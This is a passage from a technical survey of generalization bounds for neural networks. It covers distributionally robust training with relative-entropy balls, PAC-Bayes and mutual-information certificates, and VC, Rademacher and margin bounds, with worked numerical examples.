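worst-case loss = min over λ > 0 of ( λr + λ · ln E[ exp(ℓ/λ) ] ).

When the average is taken over P̂, subtracting the empirical risk gives the inverse rate function with the sign of the loss reversed and P̂ in place of P. This formula requires searching over only one number instead of all distributions.

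If a network has zero loss on every training example, reweighting those examples doesn't change its average loss. The worst-case loss over all distributions Q with D(Q‖P̂) ≤ r is therefore 0 for every r, regardless of the network's loss on new data.

The ball D(P̂‖Q) ≤ r includes distributions that give probability to unseen examples. For r = 0.01, one such Q multiplies the probability of every training example by e^(−0.01), or 0.99005, and places the remaining 0.00995 on one unseen example with the maximal loss L. The log-ratio of P̂ to Q is 0.01 on every training example, so D(P̂‖Q) is exactly 0.01. The worst-case loss of the interpolating network is then 0.00995 · L, or an error rate of 0.995%. For general r, the worst-case loss is (1 − e^(−r)) · L.

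This guarantee can be useful when there are few outcomes. In the example with 160 pairs, r = 0.0192 limits the risk of every classifier with zero training error to 1.9%, while the direct bound on total variation gave only 7.5%.

For images, r = 0.01 is far too small. In the earlier example with 10 million equally likely images and 10,000 training examples, P is 6.9 nats from the empirical distribution, and a ball large enough to contain it gives a worst-case error rate of 99.9%. The worst-case error rate is also the same for all interpolating networks, good or bad. At r = 0.01, it is 0.995% both for a network that has memorised random labels and for one that has learned to recognise digits. The memorising network has a risk of 90%, and r would have to be at least ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the estimate to reach that.

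The same problem affects error rates above zero. For the zero-one loss, the worst-case error rate over D(P̂‖Q) ≤ r is the largest p with kl(q‖p) ≤ r, where q is the training error. This assumes that the classifier errs on at least one possible example, which is always true if wrongly labelled examples count as possible. Over D(Q‖P̂) ≤ r, the worst case is the largest p with kl(p‖q) ≤ r. Both values depend on the classifier only through q and rise with it, so robust training selects the same classifier as minimizing the training error.

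Robust training makes a difference for losses with more than two values. Suppose the training losses of the steady and erratic classifiers are those from the large-deviation example, which average 0.2 for both. At r = 0.01, the worst-case loss is about 0.21 for the steady classifier and 0.26 for the erratic one, so robust training selects the steady one.

### Small balls and the variance of the loss

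This preference is close to a penalty on the variance. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive it for a ball of radius ρ/n around P̂, measured by half the chi-squared divergence, which is close to relative entropy when Q is near P̂. If s² is the variance of the training losses, then

worst-case loss = empirical risk + √( 2ρs²/n ),

provided that the losses vary enough. To see why, write the weight of example i as 1/n + u_i. The u_i sum to zero, and the ball limits the sum of their squares to 2ρ/n². The increase in the average loss is the sum of u_i times the deviation of loss i from the mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(2ρs²/n), and it reaches that value when the u_i are proportional to the deviations. The formula is exact unless those u_i would make some weight negative. Even then, it overstates the increase by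 at most 2Mρ/n, where M is the range of the loss.

Van Parys and colleagues find the same leading term, √(2r) times the standard deviation, for D(P̂‖Q) ≤ r, but only if every possible outcome occurs in the sample. The table compares the worst-case error rates at r = ρ/n = 0.01:

| Training error | D(Q‖P̂) ≤ r | Half chi-squared ≤ r | D(P̂‖Q) ≤ r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
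| 5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 25.8% | 25.7% | 26.0% |

The direction hardly matters for a classifier that makes many mistakes. It matters most at zero training error, where many modern networks end up.

The variance of a convex loss is generally not convex in the parameters, so penalising it directly can create many local minima. The robust form is computationally attractive because a worst case over convex functions is convex. This advantage does not extend to neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) develops variance expansions for a wider family of divergences, and *Learning and Decision-Making with Data* (2021) shows that a direct variance penalty also has a robust interpretation, with an ellipsoidal chi-squared set.

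Duchi and Namkoong prove that the risk of the robust solution is at most its worst-case loss plus C₂ρ/n, with probability at least 1 − C₁e^(−ρ). Their ball contains only reweightings of the sample, so it normally excludes P, and C₁ and C₂ must be large enough for the bound to hold anyway. These constants depend on the loss and the set of allowed parameters. For a network that memorises its training data, the worst-case loss is zero, which leaves only the C₂ρ/n term, so the strength of the guarantee depends on C₁ and C₂. In classification experiments, the robust method improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

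### Robust training of neural networks

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) applies the ball D(P̂‖Q) ≤ r to image classifiers and also protects them against corrupted data. Its "holistic robust" loss lets an adversary shift every input by an amount from a small set N and replace a fraction α of the training examples. The relative entropy accounts for sampling error. The worst-case distribution consists of the shifted training examples and one extra point where the loss is highest.

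Finding that extra point would mean searching all possible examples, so the training algorithm uses the highest loss in the current batch instead. For each batch, it computes the shifted inputs, solves a small convex problem for the examples' weights and takes a weighted gradient step. On CIFAR-10 this adds less than 6% to the running time of ordinary adversarial training, which trains on inputs shifted to raise the loss. But the shortcut makes the worst-case loss zero whenever every loss in the batch is zero, which removes the feature that distinguishes this ball from D(Q‖P̂) ≤ r.

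The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with similar tests on MNIST (Tiny ImageNet served only for timing). These are the mean test error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Ordinary training | Relative entropy only | Adversarial training | All three protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 9.4% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| 25% of the data, 10% of labels flipped | 28.8% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 25.3% |
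| 25% of the data, attacked test images | 43.9% | 43.9% | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| 25% of the data, both corruptions | 52.2% | 49.9% | 40.6% | 36.6% |

Relative entropy alone changes little. In the third row, its results match ordinary training even in the worst of ten trials, which suggests that validation selected r = 0. The comparison also slightly favours the robust methods, because validation chose among four radii for relative entropy and 64 combinations for the full method, while ordinary training had nothing to tune. In a separate test on 5% to 50% of the data, a positive r lowered the test loss, most clearly for the smallest samples.

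The method had a larger effect on robust overfitting, in which a network's error on attacked test images rises during long adversarial training. Bennouna and colleagues attribute part of this rise to the network adapting to the particular shifts that occur in training, although their proof assumes a saddle-point condition that neural networks may violate. After 200 epochs, the error on attacked images was 53.9% with standard adversarial training and 49.6% with the relative-entropy ball added. Stopping standard adversarial training early gave a lower error of 46.9%.

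*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) proves a convergence bound for a distributionally robust training algorithm. The bound describes how well the algorithm minimises the worst-case loss, but it does not show that this loss is at least as large as the true risk.

### The guarantee for continuous inputs

When inputs are continuous, D(P̂‖P) is infinite, so P lies outside every ball D(P̂‖Q) ≤ r. For a classifier fixed in advance, the Chernoff bound still guarantees that the risk exceeds the worst-case error rate over the ball with probability at most e^(−rn). This guarantee does not require P to be in the ball, only some distribution that gives the classifier at least as high an error rate as P does.

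That argument does not cover a trained network. Bennouna and colleagues state in an appendix that the guarantee for relative entropy alone holds with probability 1 − e^(−rn + O(1)), but the memorising network is a counterexample when inputs are continuous. At r = 0.2, the largest radius in their benchmark, the network's worst-case error rate is 18%, while its risk with ten classes is 90% for every sample.

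Their main theorem avoids this by enlarging the ball. Q may now be within relative entropy r of some distribution that differs from P̂ by shifting inputs up to a distance δ and moving a fraction δ of the probability anywhere. This larger set contains P with probability at least

1 − (4/δ)^m · e^(−rn),

where m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible examples. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) gives the same guarantee for general decision problems. It holds for all classifiers at once and does not depend on the number of weights. But it requires N to include all shifts up to δ and α to be at least δ, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

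*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) makes a similar change. It combines relative entropy with the Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov distance to extend the optimality result beyond discrete distributions. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) studies related combinations.

The enlarged ball gives a useful bound when there are only a few features. Suppose there are two features between 0 and 1, two classes and 60,000 examples. If δ = 0.05, measured as the largest change in any feature, 200 balls of radius δ cover the space, and r = 0.0147 gives 95% confidence. A classifier that makes no training errors even when every input shifts by up to 0.05 then has a risk of at most 9.6%.

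For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the same δ requires about 10⁷⁸⁵ balls, and r would have to exceed 10⁷⁸⁰. If digits varied in only 15 independent ways, about 10¹⁵ balls might be enough, but r would still have to be about 70 billion. The experiments on CIFAR-10 used radii of at most 0.25. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives a positive probability at a radius of 0.25 only if about 2,850 balls or fewer can cover every possible labelled image.

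## Relative entropy between distributions over weights

A set of distributions large enough to contain P is useless for images, because there are too many possible images to cover. The better-known family of information-theoretic bounds avoids this problem by comparing distributions over the network's weights instead of distributions of data. These bounds use relative entropy to measure how far training moves the distribution over weights from one fixed in advance.

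The theory uses two distributions over weights, a prior π that must not depend on the training data and a posterior ρ that may depend on them in any way. The posterior need not come from Bayes's theorem. A randomised network draws new weights from ρ for every prediction, and R(ρ) and R̂(ρ) are its risk and empirical risk, averaged over those draws.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

For any function g of the weights, a formula that Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan published in 1975 gives

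E_ρ[g] ≤ D(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^g].

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, describes it as the common ancestor of PAC-Bayes theory and of the bounds based on mutual information. The proof is the reweighting that gave the rate function of a single classifier, with weights in place of examples. Let π_g be proportional to π(w) · e^(g(w)). Writing out the logarithms gives

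D(ρ‖π) = D(ρ‖π_g) + E_ρ[g] − ln E_π[e^g],

and dropping the first term on the right, which is never negative, leaves the formula. Equality holds when ρ is π_g.

The formula is useful because ρ appears on the right-hand side only in D(ρ‖π). If we can bound the average of e^g under a prior chosen independently of the data, we can also bound the average of g under every posterior, including one that training has fitted to the sample.

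### Deriving a PAC-Bayes bound

For the zero-one loss, let g(w) = n · kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)), where kl is the binary relative entropy. For fixed weights, by the method of types, each possible number of errors has probability at most e^(−n · kl). The average of e^g over samples is therefore a sum of n + 1 terms, each at most 1, so it is at most n + 1. Andreas Maurer lowered this bound to 2√n in 2004.

Since π does not depend on the sample, the limit still holds after averaging over weights drawn from π. By Markov's inequality, E_π[e^g] is then at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The Donsker–Varadhan formula extends this to every ρ at once, and because kl is convex, averaging the error rates first can only lower it. The result is

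kl(R̂(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ ( D(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Bounds of this type go back to David McAllester's work in 1999. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". If training leaves ρ equal to π, the bound is almost as good as one from held-out data. Each nat of relative entropy of ρ with respect to π adds 1/n to the right-hand side.

### Where the two families meet

The left-hand side contains no distribution over weights. For a fixed classifier, kl(R̂‖R) is what remains of D(P̂‖P) after merging all input-label pairs into two outcomes, "wrong" and "right". Merging outcomes can only lower relative entropy, so

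kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)) ≤ D(P̂‖P) for all weights w.

The same holds for a randomised network. Both families of bounds therefore limit the same divergence between empirical and true error rates. One uses the distance between the sample and the distribution it came from, and the other uses the distance between the posterior and the prior over weights.

In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) derive a range of bounds from this merging step alone. They also show that a Donsker–Varadhan-type variational formula gives exactly the divergence between the two merged distributions when its function takes only two values, one on the event and one outside it.

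With continuous inputs, D(P̂‖P) is infinite, but kl(R̂‖R) stays finite because it depends only on how often the classifier is wrong. A PAC-Bayes bound can therefore be useful if D(ρ‖π) is small compared with n.

The relative entropy between the posterior ρ and π can still be infinite. If π has a density, as a Gaussian does, it gives probability zero to any single setting of the weights. A posterior concentrated on one trained network then has infinite relative entropy to π, just as P̂ does to P when the inputs are continuous. The remedies are also similar. One can spread ρ out by adding noise to the weights, or coarsen the weights so that only countably many settings remain. Either way, the bound applies to a modified network rather than to the one that training produced.

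### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy took the first route in 2017 and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They built on 2002 work by John Langford and Rich Caruana, who had computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with only two hidden units, trained on several hundred examples.

Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They first ran SGD for 20 epochs. They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian that had its own mean and variance, and ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent to minimize a version of the PAC-Bayes bound. These steps widened the Gaussians where doing so raised the training error little.

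The prior was also Gaussian, with the same variance λ for every weight. Its centre was the random initialization w₀ rather than zero, so the bound charges only for movement away from the starting point. For a weight with posterior mean w and variance s, the relative entropy is

½ · ( s/λ − 1 + (w − w₀)²/λ + ln(λ/s) ).

A weight whose distribution has mean w₀ and variance λ adds nothing to the relative entropy. Its contribution grows as its mean moves away from w₀ or its variance falls below λ.

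| | One layer of 600 units | Two layers of 1,200 units | One layer of 600, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error after SGD | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Training error, randomised | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Test error, randomised | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| D(ρ‖π), in nats | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the risk | 16.1% | 22.3% | vacuous |

The first bound is easy to check. Dziugaite and Roy used a slightly different form of the theorem, which adds about 27 nats to the relative entropy for the confidence level and the choice of λ, then divides the sum by n − 1. For the smallest relative entropy in the table, this gives 0.0940. The bound is the largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.0940, and it has to be found by search because there is no simple formula for it. The binary relative entropy is 0.039 at p = 0.10, 0.083 at 0.15, 0.0931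 at 0.16, 0.0940 at 0.161, and 0.134 at 0.20, so the bound is 0.161, which is the published value. Pinsker's inequality would have given 0.245.

The 16% bound is far above the roughly 3% that held-out data gave for the same networks. But it depends on the labels, whereas the bounds from Qi and from Suzuki and Wang do not when no image repeats. The relative entropy was about 39 times as large for random labels as for correct ones. For the random labels, Dziugaite and Roy report the Pinsker form of the bound, whose added term alone is 1.35. Solving for p instead gives a risk of at most 98.9%. This is below 1 only because a bound obtained from the binary relative entropy can never exceed 1, and it is higher than the risk of guessing by coin flip.

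They suspected that SGD finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. The experiment fits this idea, since the relative entropy averaged only about 0.01 nats per weight over the 471,000 weights. It gives no guarantee for the network that SGD found, whose test error was about half that of the randomised network.

### Image classifiers in 2026

Newer certificates are much lower, mainly because researchers now learn the prior from part of the training data. This is legitimate as long as the bound uses only the remaining examples. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, did this for a convolutional network on MNIST and for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They also addressed the problem of the original network. If a certified surrogate h and the original network f give different labels on only a small share of inputs, then

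risk of f ≤ risk of h + probability that f and h disagree.

One can estimate the disagreement from fresh images without labels. The bounds hold with 99% confidence:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data used for the prior | 20% | 60% or 70% |
| D(ρ‖π), in nats | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Test error, surrogate | 0.8% | 11.3% |
| PAC-Bayes bound, surrogate | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| Test error, original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |
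| Bound, original network | 4.8% | 28.1% |

These are valid guarantees for ordinary trained networks, and far better than the 87% and 91% that Bazinet and colleagues got from Than and Phan's formula. But a relative entropy of 1.6 nats means the posterior hardly differs from the prior. Nearly all the learning happened before the bound was used, and the remaining training examples served mostly as a test set. The surrogates they compressed instead of randomising show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the setting with the best bound improved the pretrained network only marginally, if at all. The lowest certificates for the original networks, 1.8% and 17.4%, came from ordinary held-out testing, with surrogates trained on a random subset and tested on the rest.

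Moving from the surrogate to the original network also loosens the bound considerably. The two CIFAR-10 networks must disagree on at least 5.5% of images, because their error rates differ by that much, and the bound counts this disagreement as extra risk even where the original network is right. Roughly 9,000 images were used to measure disagreement. If those images had been labelled, and the original network's error rate on them had equalled its test error, the binary relative entropy would have bounded its risk below 6.6%. The method makes sense when unlabelled data are much cheaper to obtain than labels.

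Vashishtha attempts something closer to this report's main subject by putting the prior on data distributions. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard way to draw a random distribution, and the sample updates it. Training turns each data distribution into weights, so the prior and updated processes each produce a distribution over weights. The relative entropy between these two distributions is at most the relative entropy between the updated process and the prior. The reported certificates for convolutional networks with up to 4.2 million weights on MNIST are 8.8% to 9.4%.

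These certificates do not follow from the argument. Vashishtha's prior spreads its probability over continuous inputs, so a distribution drawn from it almost never gives positive probability to a training example, while one drawn from the posterior always does. The relative entropy between the prior and the posterior is therefore infinite. Vashishtha computes it on a histogram with 256 cells, which gives a finite value by underestimating it, so the resulting bound may be smaller than the actual gap. With a single cell, the relative entropy would be zero, and the theorem would then limit the gap of any network trained on 60,000 images to 0.9 percentage points, even if the network had memorised them. Like Than and Phan's bound, the published bound adds the same amount to every network's training error, here 8.7 percentage points.

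### Language models

For language models, coarsening has worked better than noise. Suppose π gives each network a probability of e^(−L), where L is the length in nats of a code describing the network. If ρ puts all its probability on one network, D(ρ‖π) is that network's L. This gives the weighted union bound again, which is tighter for networks that compress well.

Lotfi and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained only a small set of low-rank changes to the weights and restricted these to a random subspace. For chunks of 1,024 tokens, their best upper bounds were 96.2% for the next-token prediction error and 12.1 bits per token for the loss, compared with 15.6 bits for uniform guessing. The bounds are non-vacuous, but they require compressing the model so much that it generates strings of disconnected words.

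The obstacle was the number of independent examples, since a model can have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Tokens are far more numerous, but they depend on one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) avoids this problem by bounding the average loss the model would have if each token were drawn again while the text before it stayed the same. Each token's deviation from its expected loss has mean zero given the earlier text, and concentration inequalities for such sequences do not require independence. Much milder compression is then enough, and the quantized GPT-2 with the best bounds writes visibly more coherent text.

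Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened this by taking the spread of the losses into account. For N weights stored in b bits each, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the main quantity is C = b · ln 2 · N/D, and

risk ≤ empirical risk + C · ln V + Σ · √C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

Σ measures the spread of the losses. The term √(2C) accounts for mixing the predictions with a uniform distribution, which keeps the logarithmic loss finite. The quantization gap is the rise in training loss from rounding the weights.

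Their typical case has 20 tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens. C is then about 1/9, and the four added terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats per token, the bound is 3.8, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly at random. They checked the terms on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. When tokens grow in proportion to weights, C stays constant while Σ and the quantization gap shrink, so the bound improves as models get larger.

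This is the strongest result of its kind for language models among those described here, but it applies to the rounded and smoothed model, not to the original. It also does not bound the loss on new documents, because its contexts come from the training text.

Bazinet and colleagues computed upper bounds on the risk of original, unrounded language models on a simpler task, classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the bounds were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2. The test losses were 0.012 for DistilBERT and 0.010 for GPT-2.

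### Mutual information

PAC-Bayes bounds hold for the particular training set used, whereas Xu and Raginsky's bound concerns the average gap over training sets S drawn from P. It follows from applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to two distributions over pairs of weights W and samples S. Under the first, W is the result of training on S, and under the second, W is the result of training on another sample, independent of S. The relative entropy between the two distributions is the mutual information I(W;S).

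Let g be λ times the gap on S. Suppose that the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian, which means that J(λ), the function behind the rate of a single classifier, never exceeds λ²σ²/2. A loss between 0 and L satisfies this with σ = L/2. Under the second distribution the weights do not depend on S, so the gap is an average of n independent terms and ln E[e^g] is at most λ²σ²/(2n). The formula then gives

λ · E[gap] ≤ I(W;S) + λ²σ²/(2n).

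Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(2n · I(W;S))/σ, leads to

E[gap] ≤ √( 2σ² · I(W;S) / n ).

The mutual information also equals the average of D(ρ‖π) over training sets when the prior π is the average of all the posteriors ρ. This choice of π minimizes the average relative entropy, but computing it requires knowing P.

Moving from data to weights does not improve the bound for a network that memorises. If the weights determine the histogram of the sample, I(W;S) is at least the average of −ln Pr(P̂), which, by counting types, is at least n times the average of D(P̂‖P). In the earlier example with 10 million equally likely images and 10,000 training examples, the average of −ln Pr(P̂) is about 79,000 nats, or 7.9 per example, so the bound is at least 1.99, slightly worse than the 1.86 from Pinsker's inequality. With continuous data and a deterministic training algorithm, I(W;S)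 can be infinite.

### Conditional mutual information

In 2020, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou used a thought experiment to derive a bound that is always finite. They draw 2n examples in n pairs, and a coin flip for each pair decides which member goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much information the trained weights give about the coin flips once all 2n examples are known. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average generalization gap is at most √(2 · CMI/n).

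A coin flip carries at most ln 2 nats, so CMI never exceeds n · ln 2. The definition guarantees only that CMI bounds are finite, although *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) calls them always non-vacuous. Every flip can be recovered from the memorising network, so its bound is √(2 · ln 2), or 1.18.

Lu and colleagues vary the number of held-out examples, m. Their main illustration is a learner that estimates the bias of a coin by the share of heads in n flips, with squared error as its loss. If heads have probability 0.4, the true average gap is 0.48/n. A version of CMI that holds out only one example gives a bound that tends to 0.58 and does not shrink with more data, because one can tell from the share of heads in the training set whether the missing flip was heads or tails. As m grows, the new bounds approach those based on ordinary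 mutual information, which do shrink with more data. For 1,000 flips, the mutual-information bounds are about 0.046 for the whole sample and 0.016 when one bounds the information about each flip separately, compared with a true gap of 0.00048.

Other versions replace the weights with the network's losses on the 2n examples. These losses are easier to handle and give tighter bounds. Bazinet and colleagues point out that CMI bounds hold only on average or limit the error on the held-out half instead of the true risk, and that they need additional labelled data.

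### Lower bounds from convex optimization

The generalization gap is small when the weights carry little information about the training data, but it can also be small when they carry a lot. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* for stochastic convex optimization, where the loss is convex in the weights, changes at most in proportion to a change in the weights, and the weights stay within a fixed distance of zero. With suitable settings, the gap of gradient descent shrinks like 1/√n, regardless of the number of weights.

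In their example, each data point is a long string of random zeros and ones, with one weight per position. The strings are so long that some positions are zero in every training example. Gradient descent moves the weights at those positions by a recognisable amount, so anyone who sees the weights can find the positions. A held-out example will almost certainly have a one in at least one of them, which shows that it wasn't in the training set. CMI then grows in proportion to n and I(W;S) grows at least as fast as n³, so neither bound falls below a constant.

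Adding Gaussian noise does not help, because noise strong enough to hide the pattern also changes the loss by a constant amount. Haghifam and colleagues extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds and say it casts doubt on using such noise to study deep networks.

The example is extreme because the number of weights grows faster than 2^n, reaching about 4 × 10¹⁸ for 50 training examples. The example does not contradict the non-vacuous bounds for real networks, where this kind of noise works. Later counterexamples need far fewer weights, on the order of n⁴ · ln n.

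Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, change the bound to handle the later counterexamples. They project the trained weights onto a random space of much lower dimension, round them, and compute CMI for the result. To bound the original network's average gap, they add a term that limits how much it can differ from the compressed network's. On these examples the new bound shrinks like 1/√n again, though they note that an earlier compression argument had already handled the example of Haghifam and colleagues. Unlike most certificates for compressed networks, this bound applies to the original training algorithm. But it bounds only the algorithm's average gap over training sets, so it does not certify any one trained network.

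## Comparison with bounds based on model complexity

Bounds based on weights and bounds based on data both compare two distributions. An older approach counts the ways a class of classifiers can label a sample. If there are few, the class is unlikely to contain a classifier that fits the training data by luck.

### VC dimension

A class of binary classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot separate any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers on p features, the VC dimension is p + 1.

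A class with VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d different labellings of m inputs, provided that m is at least d. Zhao attributes this limit to Sauer and Shelah. For large m it is far below 2^m, so a union bound over labellings can work even when the class is infinite. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size, which is why 2n appears in the result. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, give it with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

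|gap| ≤ √( ( 8d · ln(2en/d) + 8 · ln(4/δ) ) / n ).

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 95% confidence, this is below 1 only if d is at most about 1,140. A linear classifier on 28 by 28 colour images has 2,352 inputs and a VC dimension of 2,353, so even its bound is 1.34. (MNIST has fewer pixels and more images, and a linear classifier that separates two groups of digits gets 0.79.)

The bound is much worse for neural networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, with an extra logarithmic factor. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 1,735,178 parameters would therefore have a VC dimension of about 6.9 million, ignoring the logarithm and the constants. The formula above then has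 a negative number under the square root, because its limit on the number of labellings holds only when 2n is at least d. The only limit left is 2^(2n), the number of all possible labellings, which gives a bound of 3.3. Even if the VC dimension only equaled the number of parameters, it would take about 76 million images to bring the bound below 1.

### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension describes the hardest set of inputs, which may look nothing like the training images. Rademacher complexity uses the actual inputs. Give each training input x_i a random label σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the classifiers in a class H also answer +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

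R̂_n(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σ_i · h(x_i) ].

If the best classifier in the class gets a share e of the random labels wrong on average, the complexity is 1 − 2e. It is 1 for a class that can fit any labels and close to 0 for one that does little better than guessing. For the error rate, the standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

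gap ≤ R̂_n(H) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The second term is only 0.018 for 50,000 images, so the bound depends almost entirely on how well the class fits random labels, which is easy to test by experiment.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the random-label experiments on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier, without changing the learning rate schedule or any other setting. The table shows the results without explicit regularization. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the correct labels.

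| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, correct labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 10.5% |
| One layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 50.5% | 10.6% |

The networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew, so the networks still learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones. On ImageNet, an Inception V3 network trained on random labels reached 95.2% training accuracy and 0.1% test accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. With dropout and a weight penalty, it still fitted 91.2% of the random labels.

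Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is close to 1, which makes the bound on the gap about 1.02 for CIFAR-10. This is an inference, because their experiments used ten classes and the definition uses two labels. They also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + p weights can produce any labels for n distinct inputs with p features each. The network projects the inputs onto one direction, which turns them into n different numbers. Each hidden unit has its threshold just below one of these numbers, so the units switch on one after another as the numbers increase. The first output weight sets the answer for the smallest number, the second corrects the answer for the next number without affecting the first answer, and so on. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 102,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

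*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment is evidence against the idea that training uses only a simple part of a rich class. If training were confined to a simple set of classifiers, the training error on the random labels would have been high. Training can still prefer simple classifiers when the data allow them, but a bound for a fixed class does not capture this preference.

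### A margin bound for networks

Margin bounds try to capture it through the weights that training actually produced. The margin of an example is the network's output for the correct label minus its highest output for any other label. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examine a bound of this kind by Neyshabur and colleagues. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

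risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + ( B · depth · √width / (γ√n) ) · Π‖W_k‖ · dist.

Here B is the largest Euclidean norm of any input, W_k is the weight matrix of layer k, and ‖W_k‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The last factor, dist, measures how far training moved the weights from their initial values Z_k. It is the square root of the sum over layers of ‖W_k − Z_k‖_F²/‖W_k‖², where ‖·‖_F is the Euclidean norm of a matrix's entries treated as one vector.

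Nagarajan and Kolter evaluated the bound on MNIST for a fully connected network of depth 5 and width 1,024. They trained it with SGD, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With 60,000 images, depth · √width/√n is 0.65. In a network without biases, the factor B · Π‖W_k‖/γ is at least 0.71, because a margin of γ requires an output of length at least γ/√2 and the layers can multiply an input's length by at most Π‖W_k‖. So the added term is at least 0.46 · dist whatever the weights, before constants and logarithms. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the existing bounds for unmodified deep networks as too large to be informative at realistic sample sizes.

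Their new finding was that the bound grew with the number of examples, n. It grew like n^0.68, because the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n and dist grew too, while the test error fell like n^(−0.43). With 16 times as many images, the test error fell to 30% of its earlier value and the bound became 6.6 times as large. The bound scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

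A small norm is not a reliable sign of generalization either. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, and the smallest-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm to 390 but lowered the error to 0.6%. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained for the study. Some measures looked promising, and others failed surprisingly.

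### Restricting the class to what training finds

A natural response is to shrink the class to the classifiers that the training algorithm returns on typical samples from P. No valid uniform bound for the trained network can use a smaller class. Nagarajan and Kolter use a linear classifier to prove that even a uniform bound over this class can fail.

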